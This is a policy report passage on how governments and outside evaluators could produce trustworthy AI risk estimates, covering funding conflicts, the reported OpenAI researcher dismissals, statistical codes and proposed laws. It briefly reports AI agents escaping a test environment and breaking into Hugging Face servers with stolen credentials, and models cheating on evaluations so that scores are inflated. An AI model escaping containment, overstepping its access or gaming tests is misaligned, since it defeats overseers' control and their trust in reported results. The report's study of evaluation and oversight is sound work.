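Donors can also influence what an evaluator studies without changing its results. METR aims to find out whether developers might lose control of AI, and people who worry about that are likely to fund it. A government that adopted METR's agenda would get good measurements of autonomy but very little about other risks, such as fraud or discrimination.

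AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. If a government asked METR to check AISI's estimates, METR would be checking a funder's work. AISI's grant may be too small to matter, but an official arrangement should disclose the amount.

### Free tokens and working relationships

METR refuses money from AI developers but uses large numbers of free tokens from them. Gyges points out that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's supply could be worth millions of dollars. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

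METR's own account of how that relationship affects its work is better evidence than anything its critics have found. In its risk report on four developers, METR said that any company could have left the exercise partway through without the public finding out. METR let companies redact or anonymise their confidential information and objected only when it had a fairly strong case. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

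Each choice is understandable in a pilot that depended on consent, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR stands by its conclusions. But an official series would need to make some of the comparisons that METR avoided. If one developer's monitors miss ten times as many bad actions as another's, the public should be able to see that in a table. Letting companies leave without public notice would also distort averages, because those with the worst records would have the most reason to leave.

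Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks companies to pay the market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the findings and removes anyone with a financial interest in the company from that evaluation. A fee set by contract is at least a known amount that the company can't quietly reduce partway through. But the evaluator may still hope for another contract, which could influence its findings.

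Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Free tokens arguably create operational dependence. Anthropic's first partner for evaluation inside the company was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

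A government could fairly cheaply buy the tokens that an evaluator would otherwise get free from developers. The evaluator would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which is worth more to it than the tokens.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also need employees who will explain a company's data to them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the dispute that followed was partly about this kind of contact.

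In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. OpenAI's head of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups away from intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

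On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the nonprofit Redwood Research and whom METR had hired on contract to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. The investigators asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some had set theirs to disappear. OpenAI fired all three researchers a week later.

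OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that it had ever fired anybody for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

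The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders and never received a written explanation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, and says he removed company secrets first and had permission to talk to Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

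Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier. She said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the access itself wasn't the problem.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation. Mishandling secrets can be a good reason to dismiss someone or a pretext for doing so, but the effect on evaluators could be similar either way. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and comes from one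 side, but such fear would be a natural reaction to dismissals that nobody has fully explained.

METR's work continued. Later that month OpenAI announced the results of a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside, and it redacted some of their findings. Employees who deal with an official producer need a written list of what they may tell its evaluators, an approved channel for doing so and a rule that protects them if they keep to both. Korbak has asked for clear rules of this kind. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories. This is a start, but a company can withdraw its encouragement.

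### Academics in a small field

Tenured university researchers are hard to fire and can publish without a minister's approval, but influence usually comes earlier, when they choose what to study. Hatheway reports that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and argues that academics who need corporate partnerships to use some of it end up asking different questions. A team that relies on a developer's free credits may never propose a study that would annoy the developer, and editors and readers would not know that the study was missing.

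Future employment may matter as much. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. If a volunteer group relied on doctoral students to run its tests, many would be hoping to work at the companies whose models they were testing. Even honest students might hesitate to sign a report that embarrassed a potential employer.

It would be difficult to recruit people without these personal ties. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. AISI's technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so moving the work into government wouldn't remove the ties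 either.

Bak-Coleman examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that promotes independent evaluation, and found overlapping staff, advisers and funders. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator in the forum. Such links make evaluators more likely to share assumptions about which dangers matter and what makes a good test, so agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than it appears. The links are not evidence of misconduct.

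SPI-M-O had a similar weakness, since it recruited through its members' own contacts. But AI researchers study companies that may also be their suppliers and next employers. The epidemic modellers didn't have this conflict, and the government held most of the data. A volunteer group for AI would therefore need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than SPI-M-O did, and might lose some of its best candidates as a result.

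### Which safeguards work against which kind of influence

To protect the person in charge, the rules have to limit how they can be removed. For a government agency, the best model is the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, where a minister who wants to replace the chair has to get a parliamentary committee's consent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' year without a confirmed commissioner suggests that job protection for career staff matters at least as much. For METR or a university team, the nearest equivalent is a multi-year grant that the funder can't cancel because of a finding.

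It is harder to prevent changes to what a producer measures, because tests have to change as models improve. Matsumoto's promise to announce changes in advance, with the supporting research, would suit AI well. Publishing results from the old and new tests side by side would also let readers see whether the switch had changed the trend in a convenient way. These measures don't help if a developer withholds its model, and only a legal right of access could prevent that.

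Developers could pay compulsory fees into a fund that a public body would use to buy tokens and pay evaluators. British financial firms pay for their regulator this way, and they can't reduce their fees if they dislike a report. The public body would then have influence over the evaluators, but it would be easier to hold to account than a company or a private donor.

Fixed publication dates and short, recorded early access limit ministers' influence over publication. The best available model for limiting company influence is the narrow redaction rule in Anthropic's latest terms with METR.

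Disclosing conflicts of interest is worthwhile and takes little effort. Several evaluators already use a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which covers conflicts of interest and working conditions. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic still can't tell whether the estimate is wrong. The most useful check on shared assumptions is a second estimate from people who have different funders and careers and use their own tests. An agency could find some of these people in fields such as insurance, statistics or nuclear safety, and pay for the time they need to learn how frontier models work.

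## Answering for methods and mistakes

When the British government set up AISI, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI. For a regular estimate, accountability requires the producer to publish the method, disclose how uncertain the figure is, correct errors openly, and answer to someone who can impose consequences.

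The *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, imposes all four duties on civil servants who produce official statistics. Other producers have looser obligations, as the table shows.

| Producer | Why they would publish methods, uncertainty and corrections | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servant producing official statistics | The Code requires it | The department's chief statistician, the statistics regulator, and ministers who answer to Parliament |
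| Paid contractor | The contract may require it | The client, who can withhold payment or hire someone else |
| Nonprofit | Its own policy or the terms of a grant | Its board and donors |
| Volunteer academic | Academic custom and journals' rules | The university, in cases of misconduct |

Journals usually expect researchers to describe their methods, and they publish corrections, but a weekly estimate for ministers may never go through a journal. A university can discipline a professor who invents data, but it is unlikely to discipline her for being slow to correct an unpaid forecast.

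An agency can take on these duties for outsiders by publishing the figure itself. UKHSA's *Statement of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* says that the Office for Statistics Regulation regulates the agency's statistical work. If a university's model contributes to an official UKHSA statistic, UKHSA has to explain the method and correct any mistakes, even though the Code doesn't bind the university.

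Nonprofits, universities and companies can also apply the Code voluntarily and join a public register. METR could presumably do this easily, but it could also leave the register whenever the Code became inconvenient.

### The Code and its regulator

OSR is part of the UK Statistics Authority. Its head reports directly to the Authority's chair and works independently of the statisticians OSR regulates. The third edition of the Code came out in October 2025. Humpherson (2026), OSR's director general, reminded departments' senior statisticians in *The refreshed Code of Practice for Statistics* that OSR had planned to regulate by the new edition from its release.

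The Code sets ten standards, each with a list of required practices. Producers have to explain their methods, measure error and bias where possible, and warn users before changing a method. They should also recalculate earlier figures by the new method where they can. They have to watch how people use their figures and challenge notable misuse. If a minister presented AISI's doubling time as the speed at which real attacks were improving, AISI's staff would have to point out that the figure came from narrow tests, or raise the matter with OSR.

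A department's chief statistician, or its head of profession for statistics, has the final say on methods and release dates. That person must also approve major revisions and the end of any series, which makes it harder for a minister to drop an indicator quietly.

OSR's sanctions mostly affect a producer's reputation. It assesses statistics, accredits those that meet the Code, and can take the accreditation away. Losing accreditation is a serious penalty for a statistics office, because its figures are only useful if people believe them. It would matter less to AISI, whose estimates don't appear to be accredited.

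It is unsettled whether AISI's doubling times are official statistics. But the Code has separate standards for how public bodies use figures of any kind, including research, and these apply to ministers' speeches. For example, if a minister quotes an unpublished figure, the department should publish it as soon as possible, ideally the same day. Publishing AISI's letter on the afternoon of Burnham's hearing met that standard.

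OSR may investigate how ministers use research, but it doesn't regulate the research. If AISI's estimates count as research, OSR could criticise a prime minister for quoting a doubling time carelessly, but not AISI for miscalculating it.

### Planned revisions and errors

The Code defines a scheduled revision as a change that adds data unavailable when the figure was first published. Users should expect these revisions. A correction fixes a mistake, so somebody has to find out what went wrong.

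DSIT, the science department that AISI names as its parent, has a written policy for changes of method and for mistakes. DSIT marks provisional figures with a "p" and revised ones with an "r", and explains the reason in a footnote. An error, new data or an unforeseen change of method can lead to an unplanned revision. The chief statistician decides whether a revision is substantial, meaning outside the normal range for that series. If it is, DSIT must explain its nature and scale in detail. If staff find an error before they have the right figure, they should add a note saying so.

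The policy covers official statistics and "any statistics that are used externally". A doubling time in a public blog post seems to fit that description, but when AISI lowered its estimate from 8 to 4.7 months, it gave no reason in its post.

There is no sign that anybody made an error. The AI Security Institute had called eight months an "estimated upper bound" in its December 2025 report, so it already thought the true figure might be shorter. The December chart relied entirely on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, but by May the institute had timed people on over a third of its tasks. The newer trend also started in late 2024, and developers had released more models.

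A producer can separate such causes by changing one thing at a time and recalculating. These figures are invented, apart from the first and last:

| Step | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Old estimate | 8.0 months |
| Add the newest models | 6.8 months |
| Start the trend in late 2024 | 5.2 months |
| Replace some experts' guesses with measured times | 4.7 months |

In this example, the new starting date accounts for about half of the fall and the newest models for just over a third. Changing the order of the steps could alter those shares somewhat, but readers would still learn much more than from the two headline figures alone. The producer could also use the breakdown to answer a politician who alleged manipulation, as President Trump did about the jobs figures.

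### What GATHER requires

Health statisticians faced similar complaints. The World Health Organization (WHO) and academic groups publish estimates for many countries that have little data of their own. *Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) describes officials who could hardly recognise their own country's data after the estimators' adjustments. When two groups published different figures for the same country, officials had to explain the difference to ministers.

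An expert group convened by WHO responded in 2016 with the *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting* (GATHER), a checklist of 18 items that researchers should report every time they publish new estimates.

The checklist starts with what exactly the estimate measures and who paid for the work. The next six items cover the input data. Researchers have to explain how they found the data, what they left out, and which biases the data may have, and they have to provide the data in a format that is easy to analyse.

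Another six items cover the analysis. Researchers must give every step and formula, explain how they chose their model, and report the results of any tests of its performance. They must also say which sources of uncertainty they counted and which they left out, and how readers can get the code. The last four items cover the results, which must include a numerical range and a discussion of limitations. If the new estimates replace old ones, researchers must explain any change.

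An estimate can meet all 18 requirements and still be wrong. Compliance only means that readers have the main information they need to judge it, as Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues point out in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)*.

Frontier AI doesn't seem to have an agreed checklist of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. It leaves out recording and reporting to keep the review manageable.

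### An AISI estimate and a METR estimate

GATHER is for estimates that combine several sources of data, not for single studies, so applying it to AI tests is only an analogy. The table compares AISI's May 2026 post on cyber tasks with the 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues that introduced METR's time horizon, including METR's later updates.

| Requirement | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Define the indicator | Yes | Yes |
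| Describe the method | In outline | In detail, with the formula |
| Describe the data | Six tasks of at least eight hours; total number of tasks not given | 170 tasks and over 800 timed human attempts |
| Provide the data | Chart of each model's horizon | Results for each model |
| Provide the code | General testing tools are public; the post doesn't describe code for this estimate | Analysis code is public |
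| Give a range for each horizon | Yes, 50% and 95% ranges | Yes, 95% range |
| Give a range for the doubling time | Only the effect of leaving out one model: 4.1 to 5.0 months | 95% interval of 171 to 249 days |
| Explain revisions | No reason for the change from 8 to 4.7 months | Version 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones |
| Discuss limitations | Yes, at length | Yes, at length |

METR does better mainly because outsiders can redo its calculations. But it has not released everything they need, as ErnestScribbler found when trying to check the human times.

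AISI calculated the range around each model's horizon by resampling. It drew tasks and runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then recalculated the horizon. It did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the range. The range shows how much the horizon might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks. It doesn't seem to include errors in the experts' guesses about task lengths, which AISI acknowledged but didn't quantify.

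The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the doubling time is easy to mistake for a margin of error. Leaving out one model barely changes the data, so the results stay close together even when the trend is quite uncertain. A standard method called the jackknife corrects for this:

standard error = √[((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²]

Here *n* is the number of models, *d*ᵢ is the doubling time without model *i*, and *d̄* is the average of those doubling times. Suppose there were eight models and leaving out each in turn gave doubling times of 4.1, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7, 4.7, 4.8, 4.8 and 5.0 months. (Only the lowest and highest figures are AISI's.) The standard error would be about 0.65 months, and the 95% range would be roughly 3.4 to 6.0 months. The horizon might then be growing 4-fold to 11-fold a year, much wider than the range of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold that AISI's figures seem to suggest.

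### Secret tests and replication

techUK (2024), a trade body, reported that AISI would not disclose its detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. AISI has become much more open since then. In June 2026, AISI released a playbook for people who want to build their own tests, with links to open-source code. But it still keeps its most dangerous tasks secret, so that neither criminals nor developers can exploit them.

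Outsiders can check some of the work without seeing the questions. For each task, AISI could publish a code number, the human completion time, whether that time was measured or estimated, and how often each model succeeded. Anyone could then recalculate the horizons. GATHER allows for data that researchers can't share, as long as they name a contact or the institution that controls the data.

Recalculating the scores would not reveal a badly designed question or a false success, though. Models sometimes reach an answer by breaking the rules of a test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute's staff review transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated its published results. Anyone who has only the scores must trust that the staff caught every case.

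A second body could check this without making the test public. The producer would give the whole test and the transcripts to another country's institute or a national laboratory. It would also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The second body would pick tasks at random, time its own experts on them, read the transcripts, rerun a few models and announce whether its results agreed with the producer's. If 10 of 100 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

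The British and American institutes have some practice working together. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and their report, published by US AISI (2024), had sections on reviewing transcripts and presenting uncertainty. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of a newer model, Kimi K3. In a sealed check, one institute would examine the other's test, which is more awkward than testing a model together. Sharing the questions also adds another place they could be stolen from.

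The producer could also publish old tasks once they are too easy for current models. But newer models may then be trained on them, in which case the producer can't use them to link the old series to a new one.

### The committee's complaint to AISI

As a government body, AISI answers to Parliament, but a parliamentary committee struggled to arrange a meeting with it. On 7 September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI had just answered the committee's July request, but proposed a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a response by 15 September and copied the letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

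No reply appears to be public, although AISI may have answered privately. In November the committee, apparently under a new name, praised AISI's expertise in a report. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the report. The committee was concerned that AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and called for a separate regulator with legal powers. Ministers would use AISI's technical evidence to decide which risks society should accept.

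The letter shows what Parliament can do, although a badly timed meeting has no bearing on whether AISI's estimates are right. A committee can complain in public, involve the minister and recommend a new law. Three days before Byrne's letter, another House of Commons committee had sent Narayan questions about AI safety. But members of Parliament would struggle to audit a time horizon estimate, and would need a body like OSR to tell them whether the method was sound.

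### Whether formal rules would be too slow

Frontier AI changes so quickly that formal approvals and release dates might make an estimate out of date before anyone sees it. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a month's delay makes the published figure about 14% too low, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A three-month delay would make it 36% too low, but AISI took about that long to publish its February estimate without any such procedure.

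Formal approval can also be quick, as the weekly approval of R during the pandemic showed.

AISI could have published its 4.7-month estimate in February as a provisional figure, with a date for the revised one. It could also have labelled the series "official statistics in development", a temporary status for figures that a producer is still testing with users. A producer using this label must still be confident that the figures are informative. For a sudden jump like Claude Mythos Preview's, the Code allows an unscheduled release if the chief statistician approves.

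Some checks take time. The AI Security Institute warned that pressure to work fast may prevent evaluators from verifying results properly, and reported that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A provisional figure should therefore come with a list of the checks the producer has yet to finish.

Revisions can also cause problems. AbouZahr and colleagues explain that each new round of health estimates can change a country's whole historical series. A government may set a target and find a few years later that the target has already been met or never could be. Revisions could cause the same problem for an AI regulation that took effect when the time horizon passed 24 hours. The regulation would have to specify which version of the estimate counted, and the producer would have to keep every version online. DSIT's policy is too lax for this, because when DSIT revises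 a cumulative spreadsheet, it removes the old edition and supplies it only on request.

If a model solves all of AISI's longest tasks, AISI could publish the model's horizon as "more than eight hours" until it has a harder test. This would resemble the practice in WHO's statistical yearbooks, which until 1998 printed doubtful figures in italics and left a blank where WHO had no acceptable data. WHO later filled most of the gaps with modelled estimates, which readers could easily mistake for measurements.

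## Ways of dividing the work between government and outside groups

After July 2021, UKHSA published R while university groups kept running most of the models. Other institutions have divided this kind of work differently, but someone always has to supply the data, do the calculation, publish the result and decide what to do when two calculations disagree.

| Example | Supplies the data | Calculates | Publishes | Decides when groups disagree |
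|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flu and Covid-19 forecast hubs | Hospitals, through federal agencies | Dozens of mostly academic teams | The CDC | A formula fixed in advance |
| Global excess deaths in the pandemic | National governments, with many gaps | WHO and a university institute, separately | Each publishes its own figure | Nobody |
| US recession dates | Federal statistical agencies | A private committee | The same committee | The committee, by discussion |
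| Climate assessment | Climate researchers | Modelling centres around the world | An international panel | The panel's scientific authors, though governments approve the summary |

### Forecast hubs

The CDC has run flu forecasting competitions since the 2013–14 season. In April 2020, Nicholas Reich's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar project, the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, and the CDC published the hub's forecasts.

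Teams can use different models, but they must submit their forecasts in the same file format. For hospital admissions, a team submits 23 quantiles for each state and each week ahead. If its 97.5% quantile for Ohio is 400 admissions, the team thinks there is a 2.5% chance of more than 400. Software rejects files with missing or inconsistent numbers. The organisers produce the combined forecast by taking the median of the teams' figures at each quantile.

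The organisers choose the formula before they see the forecasts, so nobody has to negotiate over the result. It barely matters if one team drops out. The CDC can still withhold a forecast it doesn't trust. When forecasts of Covid-19 cases proved unreliable, it stopped summarising them for the public but kept collecting them, which gave the teams a chance to show they had improved.

The hub depended more on reliable data than on any one team. On 1 May 2024 the federal requirement for hospitals to report Covid-19 admissions lapsed, and the hub stopped collecting forecasts, even though dozens of research groups were willing to make them. The requirement returned that November, and the CDC's own forecasting centre restarted the hub.

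An AI hub could collect forecasts of how the next model will do on a secret set of cyber tasks. The hub would cost little, but AISI would still have to build and run the test, which is most of the work.

### Rival estimates of pandemic deaths

In March 2022 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a University of Washington institute funded largely by the Gates Foundation, estimated that 18.2 million more people had died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Its range was 17.1 to 19.6 million. Two months later WHO put the figure at 14.9 million, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one organization had probably understated its uncertainty.

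Excess deaths are actual deaths minus the deaths researchers expected, so a small change in the expected number can change the excess a lot. Suppose a country records a million deaths. If researchers expected 950,000, the excess is 50,000. Lowering the expected number by about 2%, to 930,000, raises the excess by 40%, to 70,000.

WHO and IHME disagreed much more about some countries than about the world as a whole. IHME estimated about 111,000 excess deaths in Japan, while WHO found fewer deaths there than expected. For India, WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths and IHME 4.1 million, both many times the official count of about 480,000 Covid-19 deaths.

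Having two producers was useful in India's case. The Indian government rejected WHO's method, and The New York Times reported in April 2022 that India's objections had delayed WHO's figures for months. IHME didn't need any government's agreement and had already published its estimate. Once both estimates were out, WHO's was harder to dismiss as a product of its method. But both relied partly on the same death registrations from Indian states, so IHME's figure was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

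When rival organisations publish different estimates, a health minister has nobody to say which figure to use. WHO and IHME had disagreed before the pandemic too. For 2010, WHO estimated 655,000 malaria deaths and IHME 1.24 million. They signed cooperation agreements in 2015 and 2018, partly in the hope of producing common estimates of the world's burden of disease, but four years after the second agreement they still disagreed about the pandemic's death toll. Those estimates depend on how many deaths would have been expected without the pandemic, which sharing data does not settle.

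It may be good that they didn't merge their work. A single estimate would have been more convenient, but outsiders would have lost an easy way to notice that something was odd about Japan. AISI and Lyptus also have different doubling times for cyber tasks, and they could publish a joint note explaining why without agreeing on one number.

### A private committee that dates recessions

In the United States, a private nonprofit called the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. Its committee of academic economists, formed in 1978, looks for a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee relies mostly on published statistics from federal agencies, such as employment and personal income. The government treats the committee's dates as authoritative by long custom.

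The committee is deliberately slow to date recessions. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun a year earlier, and in September 2010 it announced that the same recession had ended 15 months earlier. It took only four months to announce the start of the pandemic recession, but 15 months to announce its end.

Later data supported the committee's caution in 2022. The first official figures showed GDP shrinking for two quarters in a row, which many people take as the definition of a recession, and politicians argued for weeks over whether it was one. The committee never declared a recession. In 2024 the government revised its figures to show slight growth in the second of those quarters.

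At least one question about AI would suit such a committee, namely whether the pace of progress has changed. AISI could not say in May 2026 whether the newest models marked a new, faster trend. Outside statisticians could settle this later, and no minister could accuse them of protecting a department. But if the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 1.8-fold in four months and about ninefold in 15, so their decision would come too late for anyone who had to prepare. They would also need public data. Economists accept the recession dates partly because anyone can see from the same figures roughly why the committee chose them, which would not be possible with Anthropic's redacted evidence.

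### Climate assessment as a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses results from climate models run by dozens of modelling centres and runs none itself. Many of the centres take part in a project, separate from the IPCC, in which they all run the same experiments, such as simulating a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. This lets the panel's unpaid authors compare the results.

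The newest climate models disagreed about how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, with answers from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report, scientists checked the models against past climates and other evidence rather than simply averaging them, and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Governments then approved the summary line by line, as they always do.

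The AI risk modellers at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the idea of an IPCC-style body, which would draw on independently developed risk models and present one overall view. They also knew that governments wanting cautious estimates can put pressure on a consensus-based panel, and that the IPCC has tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of the projections. AI companies and their governments would have strong reasons to apply the same pressure. The paper, published in September 2026, has no detailed plan for such a body but lists its design as a subject for research.

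Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC's last two full assessments of the physical science came out eight years apart. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that even yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Most people at the workshop thought that modellers should update a risk estimate when important evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Indicators could still follow a fixed schedule. AISI could publish a time horizon every quarter, and redo an estimate such as the chance of a week-long hospital closure only when a new model or a real attack overturned one of its assumptions.

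AI already has international panels that assess the evidence, but it lacks shared experiments. AISI, METR and Lyptus could each use their own tasks to test the same three models every quarter, with the same token limit. This would not require a treaty, and it would show how much of the difference between their estimates comes from the tasks.

Workshop participants also wanted a neutral organisation, outside both government and industry, to which companies could report incidents. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Because NASA, a government agency, runs that system, the example shows that people will report to a body that can't punish them, but not that the body has to be outside government. Jackson and colleagues add that companies may need legal protection when they disclose a danger before they have fixed it.

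### Proposals for measuring the whole field

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a division of labour that still makes sense. They wanted governments to track AI continuously instead of gathering experts whenever something alarming happened. Government would set the questions and keep the core infrastructure, such as datasets and search tools. Universities and companies could do much of the work under contract or with grants.

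They wanted a strong in-house team for practical reasons. Officials who take the measurements talk to the officials who use them, so they are more likely to measure something useful. They also learn skills that other departments can borrow. A government that owns the data can reuse it and depends less on any one supplier. They also noted that a project at a think tank or company may not last as long as a function required by law.

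They also thought their plan was most likely to fail by creating a government measurement body whose measurements don't inform any decision. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without privileged access to companies. That was reasonable for their main examples, such as face recognition software, which NIST had tested from a wide range of companies. For frontier AI, it would produce out-of-date results because the strongest models are often unreleased. Their warning that private companies would pay for measurement that served their own interests if governments did nothing looks more accurate. Donors have paid for much of the measurement, but some of the most important indicators come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

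The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a similar proposal in August 2026, calling on Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That would bring the centre's budget roughly level with AISI's. The think tank had earlier suggested a staff of 184, for which $84 million works out at about $457,000 per person, including the centre's non-staff costs.

The think tank cares even more about the centre's freedom to act. The centre would report directly to a senior official, place its own staff inside AI companies and organise a group of outside evaluators. Other agencies would contribute information, such as National Security Agency data on how productive AI is in its code-breaking work, which might be better evidence about cyber risk than any test.

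Under this plan, the centre would also pay for safety work inside the companies, for instance by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams, but the experts at the workshop thought that no organisation should both support a developer and audit it. The Institute for Progress also opposes a legal duty to publish data on how far AI has automated AI research, although it wants companies to publish the data voluntarily. The centre could therefore employ 184 people and still depend on Anthropic to volunteer next year's version of the 26% figure.

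In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill to give the centre a legal basis. One of the centre's duties under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would be to "monitor and assess overall trends" in AI progress, at home and among competitors. Of these proposals, this comes closest to an official series, though it sets no indicators or dates. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

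The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. One of them, H.R. 9363, would direct the centre to measure risks from frontier AI and to help federal bodies exchange information with outsiders, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. It would authorise only $20 million a year, up from the $10 million or less that the centre gets now (Roll Call, 2026), and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0.

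### Proposals for approving individual models

Other bills would instead use many of the same tests to decide whether a particular company or model is safe enough. A country with strict approvals might still lack good statistics.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

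The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would solve the access problem better than anything that exists now, but under it each would-be verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods. Suppose one verifier finds that a developer's model completes 60% of its cyber tasks, and another finds that a rival's model completes 80% of a different set. Each result may help decide whether that model is safe, but nobody can use them to tell which model is more capable or combine them into a trend.

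The bill's supporters want verifiers to use different methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, praises the bill for letting them compete and improve their methods instead of writing one test into law. That is a good argument for approvals, since any fixed test would soon be too easy, but a statistical series needs at least one part of the test to stay the same.

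The bill could serve both purposes with a small addition. It already directs the government to set minimum requirements for assessments, and one of these could be that every verifier also runs a common set of tasks and sends the scores to CAISSI. The series would still have gaps, because only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a verifier. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, likes that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". That limit is sensible for regulation, but an official estimate of cyber risk also has to include cheap open-weight models from smaller developers.

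A 2025 Senate bill would put the testing inside government. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that developers could not release an advanced model unless they gave a federal programme whatever it asked for, including training data and model weights. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update, the Department of Energy would run the programme and try to break the models' safeguards, with help from outside assessors where feasible. Developers would get formal reports on the results. The department could probably build an excellent series of risk estimates from such tests, but it would have to be told to publish them.

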